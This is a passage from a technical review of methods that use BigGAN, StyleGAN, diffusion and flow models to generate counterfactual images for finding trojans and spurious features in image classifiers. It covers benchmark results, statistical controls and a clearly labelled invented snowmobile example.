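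The three tools that use BigGAN rank highest, entirely because of their results on natural objects. The better kind of feature visualisation did best on pasted pictures, probably because a generator trained on photographs can draw food and kitchen objects but may have trouble with a smiley face or a green star. Three of the four natural triggers were an apple, a sandwich and a donut, and ImageNet has classes for Granny Smith apples, cheeseburgers and bagels, so the benchmark may favour BigGAN more than a set of stranger objects would.

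The order of the top four could easily change with different trojans. From the images made by optimising BigGAN's activations, 98 percent of people identified the fork, but only 1 percent did so from the retrained BigGAN's images. For the pasted strawberry, 69 percent identified it from the retrained BigGAN's images and 10 percent from the optimised ones. A result of 1 percent is much worse than guessing, so the retrained BigGAN's fork images must have led people to a wrong answer. It makes sense to use more than one tool because nobody can tell in advance which will mislead them about an unknown fault.

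No tool worked reliably for style triggers, which change the whole image, while the patches cover only part of it. The 2021 paper also describes editing some of BigGAN's channels across a whole image, which changed textures, but the benchmark didn't include that variant.

The benchmark is probably easier than real debugging, because trojans tend to be strong associations between one trigger and one class, and a person picking from eight options doesn't have to think of "fork" unprompted. The benchmark also doesn't penalise a tool for suggesting faults that don't exist, which would waste a developer's time.

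### The 2024 competition and later work

The same group invited other researchers to improve on these results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that another retrained BigGAN set a new record on the twelve trojans. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks a method that uses a diffusion model second and TextCAVs, which uses no image generator, third. TextCAVs measures how sensitive the classifier is to concepts given as words, and lists the words that matter most for a class.

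Contestants could also try to identify four secret trojans, this time without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Method | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|
| Retrained BigGAN | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 |
| Diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation (optimised pixels) | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

An image generator is therefore useful but not necessary for finding faults of this kind. Prototype Generation leaves the generator out because it can add details that look sensible but don't reflect what the classifier has learned. But its method tended to show the ordinary features of a class, which hid the trojan.

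Both methods that found all four triggers compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for concepts that influenced the faulty network but not an ordinary ImageNet network, and the retrained BigGAN used differences between the two networks' predictions. This works well when someone has added a trojan to a known network. But a developer looking for an accidental fault, such as the traffic light that causes a bee to be classified as a fly, usually has no copy of the network without that fault. Style trojans remained hard to find even with the new methods.

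*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a classifier's faults to its training data by linking its answer on a new image to particular regions of particular training images. They report that this reveals small-patch shortcuts that the usual highlighting tools miss. The method needs the training images and an example of the mistake, whereas a search with BigGAN needs only the classifier and a pair of classes.

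## When a changed prediction is evidence about the classifier

Suppose a researcher edits a BigGAN picture of a palace so that clouds cover the sky, and the classifier's answer changes from "palace" to "castle". The obvious conclusion is that the classifier uses the sky to tell the two apart. When Dunn and colleagues tested classifiers with injected faults, this conclusion was right, because they had trained that rule into the classifier themselves. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the rule in advance, and the same pair of pictures has several other explanations. The conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

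1. People would still call the edited picture a palace.
2. The edit changed the sky and little else.
3. The classifier responded to the clouds, and not to flaws in the generated picture or faint noise that came with the edit.
4. Clouds have the same effect in real photographs.

Some claims don't need all four premises. To show that the classifier got one picture wrong, a researcher needs only the premise that the correct label did not change. To explain the mistake, the researcher also needs the premises about the edit and the classifier's response. To warn people who use the classifier on photographs, the researcher needs all four.

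### Whether the true label changed

A search for edits that make the classifier answer "castle" may produce an image of a castle, and about a fifth of the edited images in the 2020 study no longer showed the original class. The natural remedy is to have people vote on whether the original class is still there, but the voting procedure matters. In Dunn and colleagues' interface, judges saw the edited image only after accepting the unedited one, and the two appeared side by side. A judge who has just agreed that the unedited image shows a palace may be inclined to see the edited one as a slightly altered palace.

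Judges also answered questions about only the original class, not the target class. A building that people would accept as either a palace or a castle could therefore count as a palace, and the prediction "castle" would then count as a mistake. Showing new judges only the edited picture and asking them about both classes would avoid both problems.

A majority vote is also a fairly weak filter for disputed pictures. Suppose 60 percent of people would call an edited picture a palace and 40 percent wouldn't. The probability that at least three of five independent judges accept it is

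$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

so a picture that two in five people reject usually passes. If all five have to agree, the probability falls to about 0.08. The cost is that some good pictures fail too. One that 95 percent of people accept gets a unanimous vote only 77 percent of the time.

A researcher can also limit the size of the edit instead of collecting votes. With a tighter limit, fewer edits change the image's correct label, but the researcher also finds fewer of the classifier's mistakes. Dunn and colleagues plotted this trade-off for their experiments.

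### Whether anything else changed

People usually name the feature after looking at the two pictures, and tend to pick whatever stands out. But an edit can change several things at once, as in the volcano that a classifier labelled a goldfish. Suppose the palace edit also roughened the stone walls. The classifier's confidence in "palace" is 0.90 for the original picture, 0.85 with only the clouds, 0.30 with only the rough walls and 0.20 with both. The clouds alone account for a drop of 0.05, compared with 0.70 for the whole edit, even though they are the first thing a person notices.

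Making the four versions separately solves this if the generator can make each change on its own. Editing a single region helps if the changes are in different places, and Sauer and Geiger's separate networks for shape, texture and background help if the changes are of different types.

The smallest edit that changes a prediction isn't always the most informative. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a face that a classifier places almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a mixture of unrelated pixels are enough to change the answer, but a decisive change to the mouth alone would tell a person much more. They therefore prefer edits that change few features over edits that are small in total. Their method can also produce several edits of the same picture, each required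 to differ from the earlier ones. Clouds and rough walls, for example, might each be enough to change the answer, and a single edited picture would show only one of them.

Features that have no name are harder to deal with. As Dunn and colleagues point out, training gives a classifier no reason to use the features people have words for. To separate lions from sunflowers, it doesn't need the concept of a leg if some pattern in the fur works better. If a nameless pattern usually occurs together with clouds, an edit that adds clouds will add the pattern too, and nobody looking at the pictures could tell whether the clouds or the pattern changed the prediction.

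### Fine noise and artefacts

An optimiser that follows the classifier's gradient can change the answer through patterns that people overlook. According to *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), the smallest edit that stops a classifier from answering "bird" in practice spreads well beyond the bird. The paper penalises changes in the classifier's middle layers, after which the edits fall mostly on the object. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. The same search can therefore produce an explanation or an attack, depending on the constraints that the researcher adds.

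Editing a generator's activations can give its later layers values that they never received in training, so the edited images may not look natural even though the generator has learned to draw natural pictures. To guard against this in their small experiment on handwritten digits, Dunn and colleagues made their edits before the generator's ReLU layers, which set negative numbers to zero. Editing after those layers could have passed on negative values that the rest of the network had never received.

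Even edits that stay within the range of natural pictures can exploit noise in the classifier. Bender and colleagues point out that the classifier's output has many small local bumps and dips, some of them among natural-looking pictures. A search for the nearest natural picture that the classifier labels differently may find only the nearest dip, which reveals little about how the classifier behaves in general.

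One method trains a second network to imitate the classifier, using attacked and blended images so that the second network's output varies more smoothly. The search follows the second network's gradient but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. The final image is therefore evidence about the original classifier, although the second network influences which feature the search finds.

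Adversarially trained classifiers offer another way to get visible changes. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) notes that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce imperceptible noise, while attacks on robust ones produce changes that people can describe. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) explains an ordinary classifier by using a robust one to steer the search. This method has a similar drawback, because the visible feature may be one that the robust classifier prefers.

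### Classifiers trained on BigGAN pictures

Even if an edited BigGAN picture passes all these checks, photographs may differ from it in ways that matter to the classifier. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, measured how much BigGAN pictures leave out. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated picture of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures, and measured its accuracy on real photographs, which they call the Classification Accuracy Score. If the generator had learned the data perfectly, this score would match the accuracy of a classifier trained on photographs.

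| Training images, 256 pixels | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 77.6% |

VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator that learns to compress and reconstruct images, did much better here than BigGAN-deep, although its Inception Score and FID were much worse. In relative terms, BigGAN-deep lost 41.6 percent of the accuracy in the first column and 27.9 percent in the second. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.

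The loss of accuracy varied widely between classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN pictures misclassified every real photograph of hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. It did slightly better than the one trained on photographs for six classes (partridge, red fox, jaguar, squirrel monkey, African elephant and strawberry). With only 50 validation photographs per class, these small gains may be luck, but luck can't explain the total failure on the other four classes. A test that uses BigGAN's red foxes is therefore much more reliable than one that uses its balloons.

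The accuracy of a classifier trained on generated pictures also depends on truncation. Ravuri and Vinyals redrew any number in the latent vector whose absolute value was more than twice the truncation setting. At a setting of 0.2, the pictures had an Inception Score of 339, higher than that of real photographs, but the classifier trained on them was right only 5.1 percent of the time. Accuracy was highest at a setting of 1.5, where the Inception Score was only 109. Very clean pictures evidently show only a small part of the variety within a class.

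The classifier in this study learned from BigGAN pictures and then failed on photographs, which is the reverse of testing a photograph-trained classifier on BigGAN pictures. The score is therefore only indirect evidence about such tests. The low score mostly suggests that BigGAN's pictures cover too little of the variety in photographs, and individual pictures can still be good. But a test that uses BigGAN pictures can exaggerate how much a feature matters. If BigGAN's snowmobiles lack details that a classifier would use in photographs, removing the snow will hurt the classifier's predictions more on generated pictures than on real ones.

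Much of this gap comes from BigGAN itself. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports a score of 69.2 percent for pictures from a fine-tuned version of Imagen, a diffusion model.

### Objects that a generator leaves out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for the missing content directly. They used a segmentation network to measure the area that each of 336 kinds of object covered in 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 photographs. People, cars and fences covered less area in generated pictures of churches than in photographs of them. For bedrooms, the researchers combined the differences into a single distance, which was 428 for an early generator called WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of bedroom photographs differed by about 6, so even StyleGAN clearly didn't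 match the data. It drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

These averages don't show what happens in place of a missing person, so Bau and colleagues also tried to reproduce individual photographs. Finding a latent vector that reproduces a given photograph is very hard for a deep generator. They split off its later layers, $G_f$, and searched for activations $r$ that would make these layers draw the photograph $x$:

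$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \ell\big(G_f(r),\, x\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. Any picture that the whole generator can draw is also one that $G_f$ can draw. If $G_f$ can't draw a photograph, the whole generator can't either. The search recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, which suggests that large failures on photographs come from the generator and not from the search. This isn't quite a proof, because the search also penalised large changes to the earlier layers.

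The generators left out some objects completely, such as a large human figure in front of a church, rather than drawing them badly. In one case, a bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The omissions are hard to notice because the remaining scene can still look good.

If a generator never draws people, no search through its pictures will reveal that a classifier depends on people. Editing the activations may not help, since the later layers had trouble drawing human figures even when the search could adjust those layers' input. Bau and colleagues studied scene generators, not BigGAN, so their list of missing objects doesn't carry over. But BigGAN rarely seems to draw lemons with leaves, which looks like the same problem.

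### Training the generator with the classifier

A separately trained generator may also leave out exactly the details that a classifier uses. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) lists explanations that don't match the classifier's actual decision logic as a known problem with methods that rely on generative models. *Explaining in Style* (2021) answers this worry with StylEx, which makes the classifier part of the generator's training. The generator is a StyleGAN2, in which a long list of "style" numbers controls the channels of each layer. In each training step, an encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a latent vector, and the generator receives this vector together with the classifier's output $C(x)$. It then draws a copy:

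$$x' = G\big(E(x),\, C(x)\big)$$

Training makes the copy resemble the photograph and look realistic to a discriminator. The new part is a penalty when the classifier's output for the copy differs from its output for the original:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \text{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

If the classifier detects a disease from a tiny spot on the retina, a copy without the spot now has a high loss, even if the spot is too small to affect the other terms much.

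After training, a search procedure raises and lowers each style number on many images and records the effect on the classifier. It keeps the number with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that number has a large effect, and repeats the process on the rest. The table gives the share of 1,000 images for which changing up to ten of these numbers changed the classifier's prediction.

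| Classifier's task | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, presumably because an ordinary generator already draws beards, glasses and wrinkles. But without the classifier, the generated retinas all looked healthy, so no edit could have revealed which features the classifier uses. The worry about separately trained generators is therefore justified, but it is more serious for some subjects than others. BigGAN may be closer to the face case because the animals and objects it draws have large visible differences, although fine distinctions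 between dog breeds could be more like the retinas.

StylEx's generator can satisfy the new penalty by drawing the spot, but it could instead add a faint pattern that happens to give the right output. In a user study, people matched animations of the same change 92 to 98 percent of the time. This shows that each change has a consistent visible part, but not that the classifier responds to that part. The results on retinas and leaves are more reassuring, because the strongest changes matched known signs of disease.

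The method needs a new generator for every classifier, and its widest test covered 200 bird species, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Comparing classifiers is also harder with this method, because each generator favours the features its own classifier uses.

### The dilemma of shared data

BigGAN and most of the classifiers that researchers test with it learned from the same photographs, so they could pick up the same correlations. Suppose 98 percent of the camels in ImageNet stand on sand. A classifier that used only the ground would still recognise 98 percent of them. If BigGAN has learned the data well, it will also put 98 percent of its camels on sand. Besserve and colleagues call edits faithful if they produce only pictures that the unedited generator could have drawn. Such edits will seldom move a camel off sand, so researchers can't use most of the resulting pictures to tell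 whether a classifier recognises camels or sand.

Faithful edits give too little contrast to show whether the classifier relies on sand to recognise a camel, so the researcher can try an unfaithful edit that puts the camel on snow. If the classifier then fails, it may have relied on the sand, but it may also have failed because the picture is unlike anything in its training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the behaviour of neural networks on such unfamiliar inputs as highly unpredictable.

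An experiment by Sauer and Geiger on handwritten digits illustrates the first half of the problem. They coloured the digits so that colour almost always predicted the digit in training, but randomised the colours in the test set. A classifier trained on the coloured digits alone was right 35.9 percent of the time. Adding pictures from an ordinary GAN to the training data raised this only to 40.7 percent, presumably because those pictures repeated the link between colour and digit. Adding counterfactual pictures, which broke the link, raised it to 95.1 percent. The experiment concerns training, not testing, but pictures that repeat a correlation are uninformative in both cases.

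The dilemma is less severe when the correlation is incomplete. If 2 percent of camels in the training images stand on grass, BigGAN should generate some camels on grass too, and a researcher can sample enough images to collect hundreds of them. This fails if the generator has dropped the rare combination, as GANs often do.

A generator trained on different data would have different correlations. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* that their method, which they tested on faces, can use such a generator. But the generator's pictures may differ from the classifier's training photographs in many other ways.

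Dunn and colleagues reply that test pictures don't have to be realistic. If a classifier recognises an unrealistic palace but changes its answer when clouds appear, something is wrong with its reasoning. This is a good answer to complaints about BigGAN's general picture quality, because the pictures with and without clouds are equally unrealistic, but not to the complaint about the camel on snow, where the edit itself made the picture strange.

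The best solution is to measure the effect of strangeness separately. The researcher can leave the camel on sand and make the picture unusual in some other way, for instance by putting a lighthouse behind it. If the classifier fails as often as it does when the sand is replaced, sand has no special role. The researcher can also look at which wrong answers the classifier gives. A classifier that relies on the ground should mistake a camel on snow for something that usually appears on snow, while one that fails on unusual pictures in general should give a wider mixture of answers. This comparison works only if the researcher chose the edit without choosing a target class, because a targeted search looks for edits that produce a particular wrong answer.

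### Controls for each premise

| Premise | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The true label is the same | Votes by people who see only the edited picture | Classes that few people can tell apart |
| Only the named feature changed | A separate edit for each visible change | Features without a name |
| The classifier responded to that feature | Random edits of equal size, and other classifiers on the same pictures | Noise that affects several classifiers |
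| The result holds for photographs | Photographs with and without the feature, or copy/paste tests | Other differences between the photographs, or pasted edges |

Random edits are a good control when the researcher has chosen an edit in advance, such as swapping the channels that control the background. Swapping a random group of channels in the same layer shows how often the classifier's prediction changes after any disturbance. Some channels affect the image much more than others, so the two swaps should be chosen to change the image by about the same amount.

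For an edit that an optimiser found, the same control is far too easy to pass. In a layer with $N$ activations, a random edit of length $L$ typically has a component of only about

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{N}}$$

along any given direction. BigGAN-deep's first grid has 32,768 activations, so a random edit moves about 1/181 as far along the classifier's gradient as an equally large edit that follows it. The random edit will rarely change the answer, whether the optimised one worked through clouds or through invisible noise. A stricter test is to draw the clouds again without using the classifier's gradient at all. The copy/paste test of Casper and colleagues does this with a natural object.

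Giving the edited pictures to several classifiers helps to show whether the pictures or a classifier is at fault. If at least one classifier still labels nearly all the pictures correctly, the objects must be recognisable, and the classifiers that fail are at fault. If they all fail, the pictures may be bad, or all the classifiers may have learned the same correlation from ImageNet. But agreement between classifiers doesn't rule out fine noise. In the 2021 study, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s did much worse than usual on pixel tests made for the ordinary ResNet-50.

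### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher suspects that a classifier recognises snowmobiles partly by the snow. BigGAN generates 200 snowmobile images that the classifier labels correctly, and the researcher swaps a group of channels to turn the snow into grass. The classifier's prediction changes for 110 of the 200 images.

New judges then reject 40 of the unedited pictures, and 30 of the remaining edited ones because the machine now looks more like a lawn mower. This leaves 130 pairs. The researcher makes two more versions of each of these pictures, one with a random swap of equal visible size and one with palm trees behind the snow, which the judges rate as equally strange. The judges still recognise a snowmobile in all of them.

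| Edit | Pictures | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, before the votes | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| Grass, after the votes | 130 | 65 (50%) |
| Grass, with the rider unchanged | 80 | 36 (45%) |
| Random swap | 130 | 26 (20%) |
| Palm trees | 130 | 33 (25%) |

In 50 of the pictures, the swap also removed the rider. The answer changed nearly as often in the other 80, so the missing rider explains little of the effect. Grass changed the answer in 30 percentage points more of the pictures than the random swap did (95 percent interval about 19 to 41), with 52 pictures failing only with grass and 13 only with the random swap. Strangeness might account for the 25 percent failure rate with palm trees, but the rate with grass was about 25 points higher. The wrong answers also fit the suspicion, since 40 of the 65 on grass were "lawn mower" or "tractor", compared with 4 of the 33 with palm trees. A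 second classifier labels 118 of the 130 grass pictures correctly, so the pictures are good enough.

Finally, the researcher collects 100 photographs of snowmobiles on snow and 100 on grass, matched for angle, size and whether there is a rider. The classifier gets 93 of the snow photographs and 81 of the grass photographs right, a gap of 12 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 21. The classifier does seem to rely on snow, but for someone who wants to use it on photographs, 12 points is a far better estimate of the problem than the original 55 percent.

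## Real photographs, and diffusion and flow models in place of BigGAN

BigGAN can only edit images it generated, so a researcher still has to check the result on photographs. Editing photographs directly would remove that step. With a GAN, this requires inversion (finding the generator input that reproduces a given photograph), which works poorly with BigGAN. Diffusion and flow models can start from the photograph, and most recent work uses them. But few of the newer methods have quantitative results on ImageNet, and several were tested on tiny images or a single subject such as faces.

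### Inversion

The basic method holds the class $y$ fixed and follows the gradient to the latent vector whose picture is closest to the photograph $x$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell\big(G(z, y),\, x\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. If the match is good, the researcher can edit the photograph like any other BigGAN picture.

*Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation* (Pan, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) tests this and four other methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, one from each class. The table gives the mean squared error for pixel values from 0 to 1, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 each time the squared error falls to a tenth.

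| Method | PSNR | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Train an encoder to estimate $z$ | 11.39 | 0.0850 |
| Optimise $z$ | 15.97 | 0.0296 |
| Encoder, then optimise $z$ | 16.46 | 0.0283 |
| The same, with small changes to early activations | 22.49 | 0.0069 |
| Optimise $z$ and the generator's weights | 32.89 | 0.0013 |

An error of 0.0296 means a typical pixel is off by about 17 percent of the full range. The reconstructions often differ visibly from the photographs in their objects, textures and backgrounds, so how a classifier labels a reconstruction is weak evidence of how it labels the original photograph.

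Part of the problem is that BigGAN can't reproduce most photographs. With the class fixed, the 256-pixel version has 140 numbers to describe 196,608 colour values. *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019) reports that a search over the latent vector closely recovered BigGAN's own pictures, but for real photographs found only pictures with related content. The search itself is also hard. In *Towards Vivid and Diverse Image Colorization with Generative Color Prior* (2021), optimising $z$ produced poor pictures and very long latent vectors, unlike those BigGAN received in training. The researchers suspected that the attention block was the cause, and a penalty on the vector's length helped.

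Letting an inversion adjust more of the generator gives a closer match to the photograph but creates new problems. *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing* (2022) gives each part of BigGAN-deep its own latent vector and also changes the activations at two depths. It takes the class from a ResNet-50's prediction and keeps it fixed. For photographs that the ResNet-50 misclassifies, which matter most to someone studying mistakes, the inversion therefore starts from the wrong class.

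Retraining the generator on one photograph gives by far the closest match, but it can damage what the generator has learned about other images. To limit this, Pan and colleagues compared images using the features of BigGAN's discriminator and, for some tasks, retrained the early blocks before the later ones. Adding noise to $z$ afterwards still changed a dog's pose and size in plausible ways, so the generator had kept some of what it had learned. *High-Resolution GAN Inversion for Degraded Images in Large Diverse Datasets* (2023) argues that retraining from a wrong latent vector disrupts the generator, and uses StyleGAN-XL, a later ImageNet generator, to get better results at restoring damaged photographs. Retraining also gives each photograph its own generator, so the same edit may affect two photographs differently.

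### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images. In training, a program mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the photograph fades into noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to estimate $\epsilon$. Its estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ also gives a guess at the clean photograph:

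$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. To edit a photograph towards class $k$, a researcher can do the following:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to some intermediate step $t$.
2. Use the network to guess the clean picture $\hat x_0$, and pass the guess to the classifier.
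3. Compute how the classifier's confidence in $k$ changes with each value in $x_t$.
4. Remove some noise and shift the result along that gradient:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t(x_t) + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t} \log f_k(\hat x_0) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Here $\mu_t(x_t)$ is the network's slightly cleaner image, $\eta$ is a small amount of fresh noise with spread $\sigma_t$, and $s$ sets how strongly the classifier steers the image. This method doesn't require finding a latent vector, because the noisy photograph still contains the layout of the scene. But the network has to fill in whatever the noise has destroyed, so the result can differ from the photograph for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Running the same steps with $s = 0$ would show how large those differences are.

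The second step is difficult because an ordinary classifier was trained on clean photographs, so its input must be a clean guess. DiME, the first method of this kind, gets one by running the whole denoising process again at every step. With 100 steps, that takes about 5,000 passes through the network instead of 100. FastDiME uses the one-pass guess $\hat x_0$ and runs roughly 20 times faster, according to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026). However, *FiRe* (2026) points out that errors in this guess can make the classifier's gradient unstable.

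Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, object to methods that need a separate classifier that can handle noisy images. They build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of named concepts that a user can switch on or off. This is more useful for designing a new system than for finding out why an existing ResNet-50 made a mistake.

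### Counterfactual images on ImageNet

Augustin and colleagues brought diffusion counterfactuals to ImageNet in 2022. They start from a partly noised photograph and guide the denoising with two gradients, the first from the classifier they want to explain and the second from an adversarially trained classifier. If the second gradient points too far away from the first, they project it onto a cone around the first, which limits the adversarially trained classifier's influence on the result.

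*DiG-IN* (2023), by some of the same researchers, removes the robust classifier. It also doesn't need a diffusion model trained on the classifier's dataset, so the same procedure works on ImageNet, cars, birds and food. In a user study with randomly selected images, people rated its pictures as more realistic than those of the 2022 method and better at showing the target class. These ratings don't measure what the classifier responds to.

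*DiG-IN* has other uses that resemble the earlier work with generators. It makes pictures that excite single units inside a classifier, and in one ImageNet network these pictures showed subtle differences between four units that all respond to some kind of water. For each photograph that the image-text classifier CLIP gets wrong, it also generates a version that CLIP would get right.

A counterfactual explanation of this sort usually turns the object into the target class, so the classifier's new answer is correct. The picture is evidence of a fault in the classifier only when the answer changes but the object doesn't.

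ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of different classes, and some well-known methods have covered very few of them. According to Sevellec and colleagues, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* tested three pairs, and C3LT, an older GAN method, showed pictures for five, made from GAN samples instead of photographs. C3LT needs a separate model for each unordered pair, or 499,500 models for all of ImageNet.

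Realism is also hard to measure. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, far too few to estimate the covariance of the 2,048 features needed to compute the FID between edited pictures and real photographs of the target class.

Newer methods focus on where the edit falls. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose a region and changes only that region, with no extra training. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a flow model and aims to preserve regions accurately. A mask makes it easier to see what changed, which helps in checking the premise that the edit changed little else. It is less useful when the evidence is spread over the whole scene, as with fog or evening light.

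### Flow matching

A flow model also turns noise into a picture, but it learns a velocity instead of an amount of noise. For any image $x_t$ on the way, at a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the network $v_\theta$ gives the direction and speed in which every pixel value should move:

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Training is simple. A program picks a noise image $x_0$ and a photograph $x_1$, chooses a random time, and takes the point on the straight line between them, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$. Anything moving along that line at constant speed has velocity $x_1 - x_0$, so the network learns to reduce

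$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

Many lines pass close to the same point, and the network learns their average velocity there. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and takes small steps, $x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t)$.

The model can also run these steps backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would produce it, apart from the error caused by finite steps. Inversion, which was difficult with BigGAN, then needs no search.

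Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, use this to change an image's class. Their flow works on the latent vectors of another generator and takes the class as an extra input. They run it backwards with the class $y$ that the classifier gave, which removes information about the class, then forwards with the target class $y'$:

$$z_{\text{noise}} = z + \int_1^0 \gamma\, v_\theta(z_t, t, y)\,dt, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{noise}} + \int_0^1 \gamma\, v_\theta(z_t, t, y')\,dt$$

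With $\gamma$ below 1, each round trip replaces only part of the class information. The method repeats these small trips until the classifier gives the target class. It uses the classifier's answers but not its gradients, so in principle a person could take the classifier's place.

On handwritten digits, the classifier gave the target label to 98.7 percent of the counterfactual images, against 82.8 percent for a search that optimised the latent vector. Cao and colleagues also trained a galaxy classifier on a fifth of its dataset, then added counterfactual images labelled with their target classes to the training data. Accuracy fell from 81.1 to 79.7 percent, but rose to 82.4 percent when they first pushed the images further into the target class. Evidently many images just across the classifier's boundary didn't show the target class, which makes them bad training data but more interesting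 to someone looking for the classifier's mistakes.

*CounterFlow*, by Sevellec and colleagues, edits images without using noise. It pairs an image that the classifier assigns to one class with a similar image that the classifier assigns to another, and trains a flow to turn the first into the second. The network receives both classes as input, and a second loss trains it to produce images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Each edit takes 40 steps.

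On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave every edited image the target label. FastDiME succeeded on only 16 percent of images and took about 900 times as much computation per image, though its low success rate suggests that its diffusion model was poorly suited to such small images.

Some other results suggest that these pictures depend only loosely on the classifier. Without the second loss, the flow still changed the classifier's answer for 68.9 percent of images, using only what it had learned about how the two groups differ. In another test, the researchers left out the normalisation of the classifier's input, which cut its accuracy from 94.8 to 86.3 percent, but the FID scores of the edited images moved by less than two points. Sevellec and colleagues count this as a strength, since the method works for any classifier. But if two classifiers that make different mistakes get similar explanations,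 the explanations may mostly show how frogs differ from ships. The FID can't show whether this is the case, because it compares whole sets of pictures.

They also looked at the classifier's answer along the way. In most examples it changed early, and the remaining steps only made the new object more plausible. The finished picture therefore contains many differences that weren't needed to change the classifier's answer. A researcher who wants to know what changed the answer should look at the step where it changed.

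### Which images the recent methods tested

| Study | Generator | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Flow on the latent vectors of other generators | Handwritten digits, galaxies, StyleGAN3 faces |
| Zaher and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 | Animal faces, human faces, plant leaves |
| Sevellec and colleagues | Flow on pixels | Handwritten digits (28×28), CIFAR-10 (32×32) |

None of the three used ImageNet. *LeapFactual* used large, 1,024-pixel images of faces, but a generator produced them, so the test avoids the difficulty of inverting real photographs.

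*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), in the second row, shows that a good generator doesn't prevent adversarial noise. Zaher and colleagues compared five ways of searching StyleGAN2's latent space on animal faces, and all five changed the classifier's answer for 92 to 98 percent of images. They then measured whether each edited image had moved to a part of feature space where real images of the target class lie, with a positive score meaning that it had. The search that changed the most answers, 98 percent, scored −0.48, so its images typically had not moved there. Their own method changed 95 percent of the answers and scored 0.74.

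Their method looks for a whole path of pictures instead of a single end point. It starts with a chain of latent vectors $z_0, \dots, z_T$ from the input to some picture of the target class, and adjusts the chain to reduce

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\| h_k(G(z_{i+1})) - h_k(G(z_i)) \big\|^2$$

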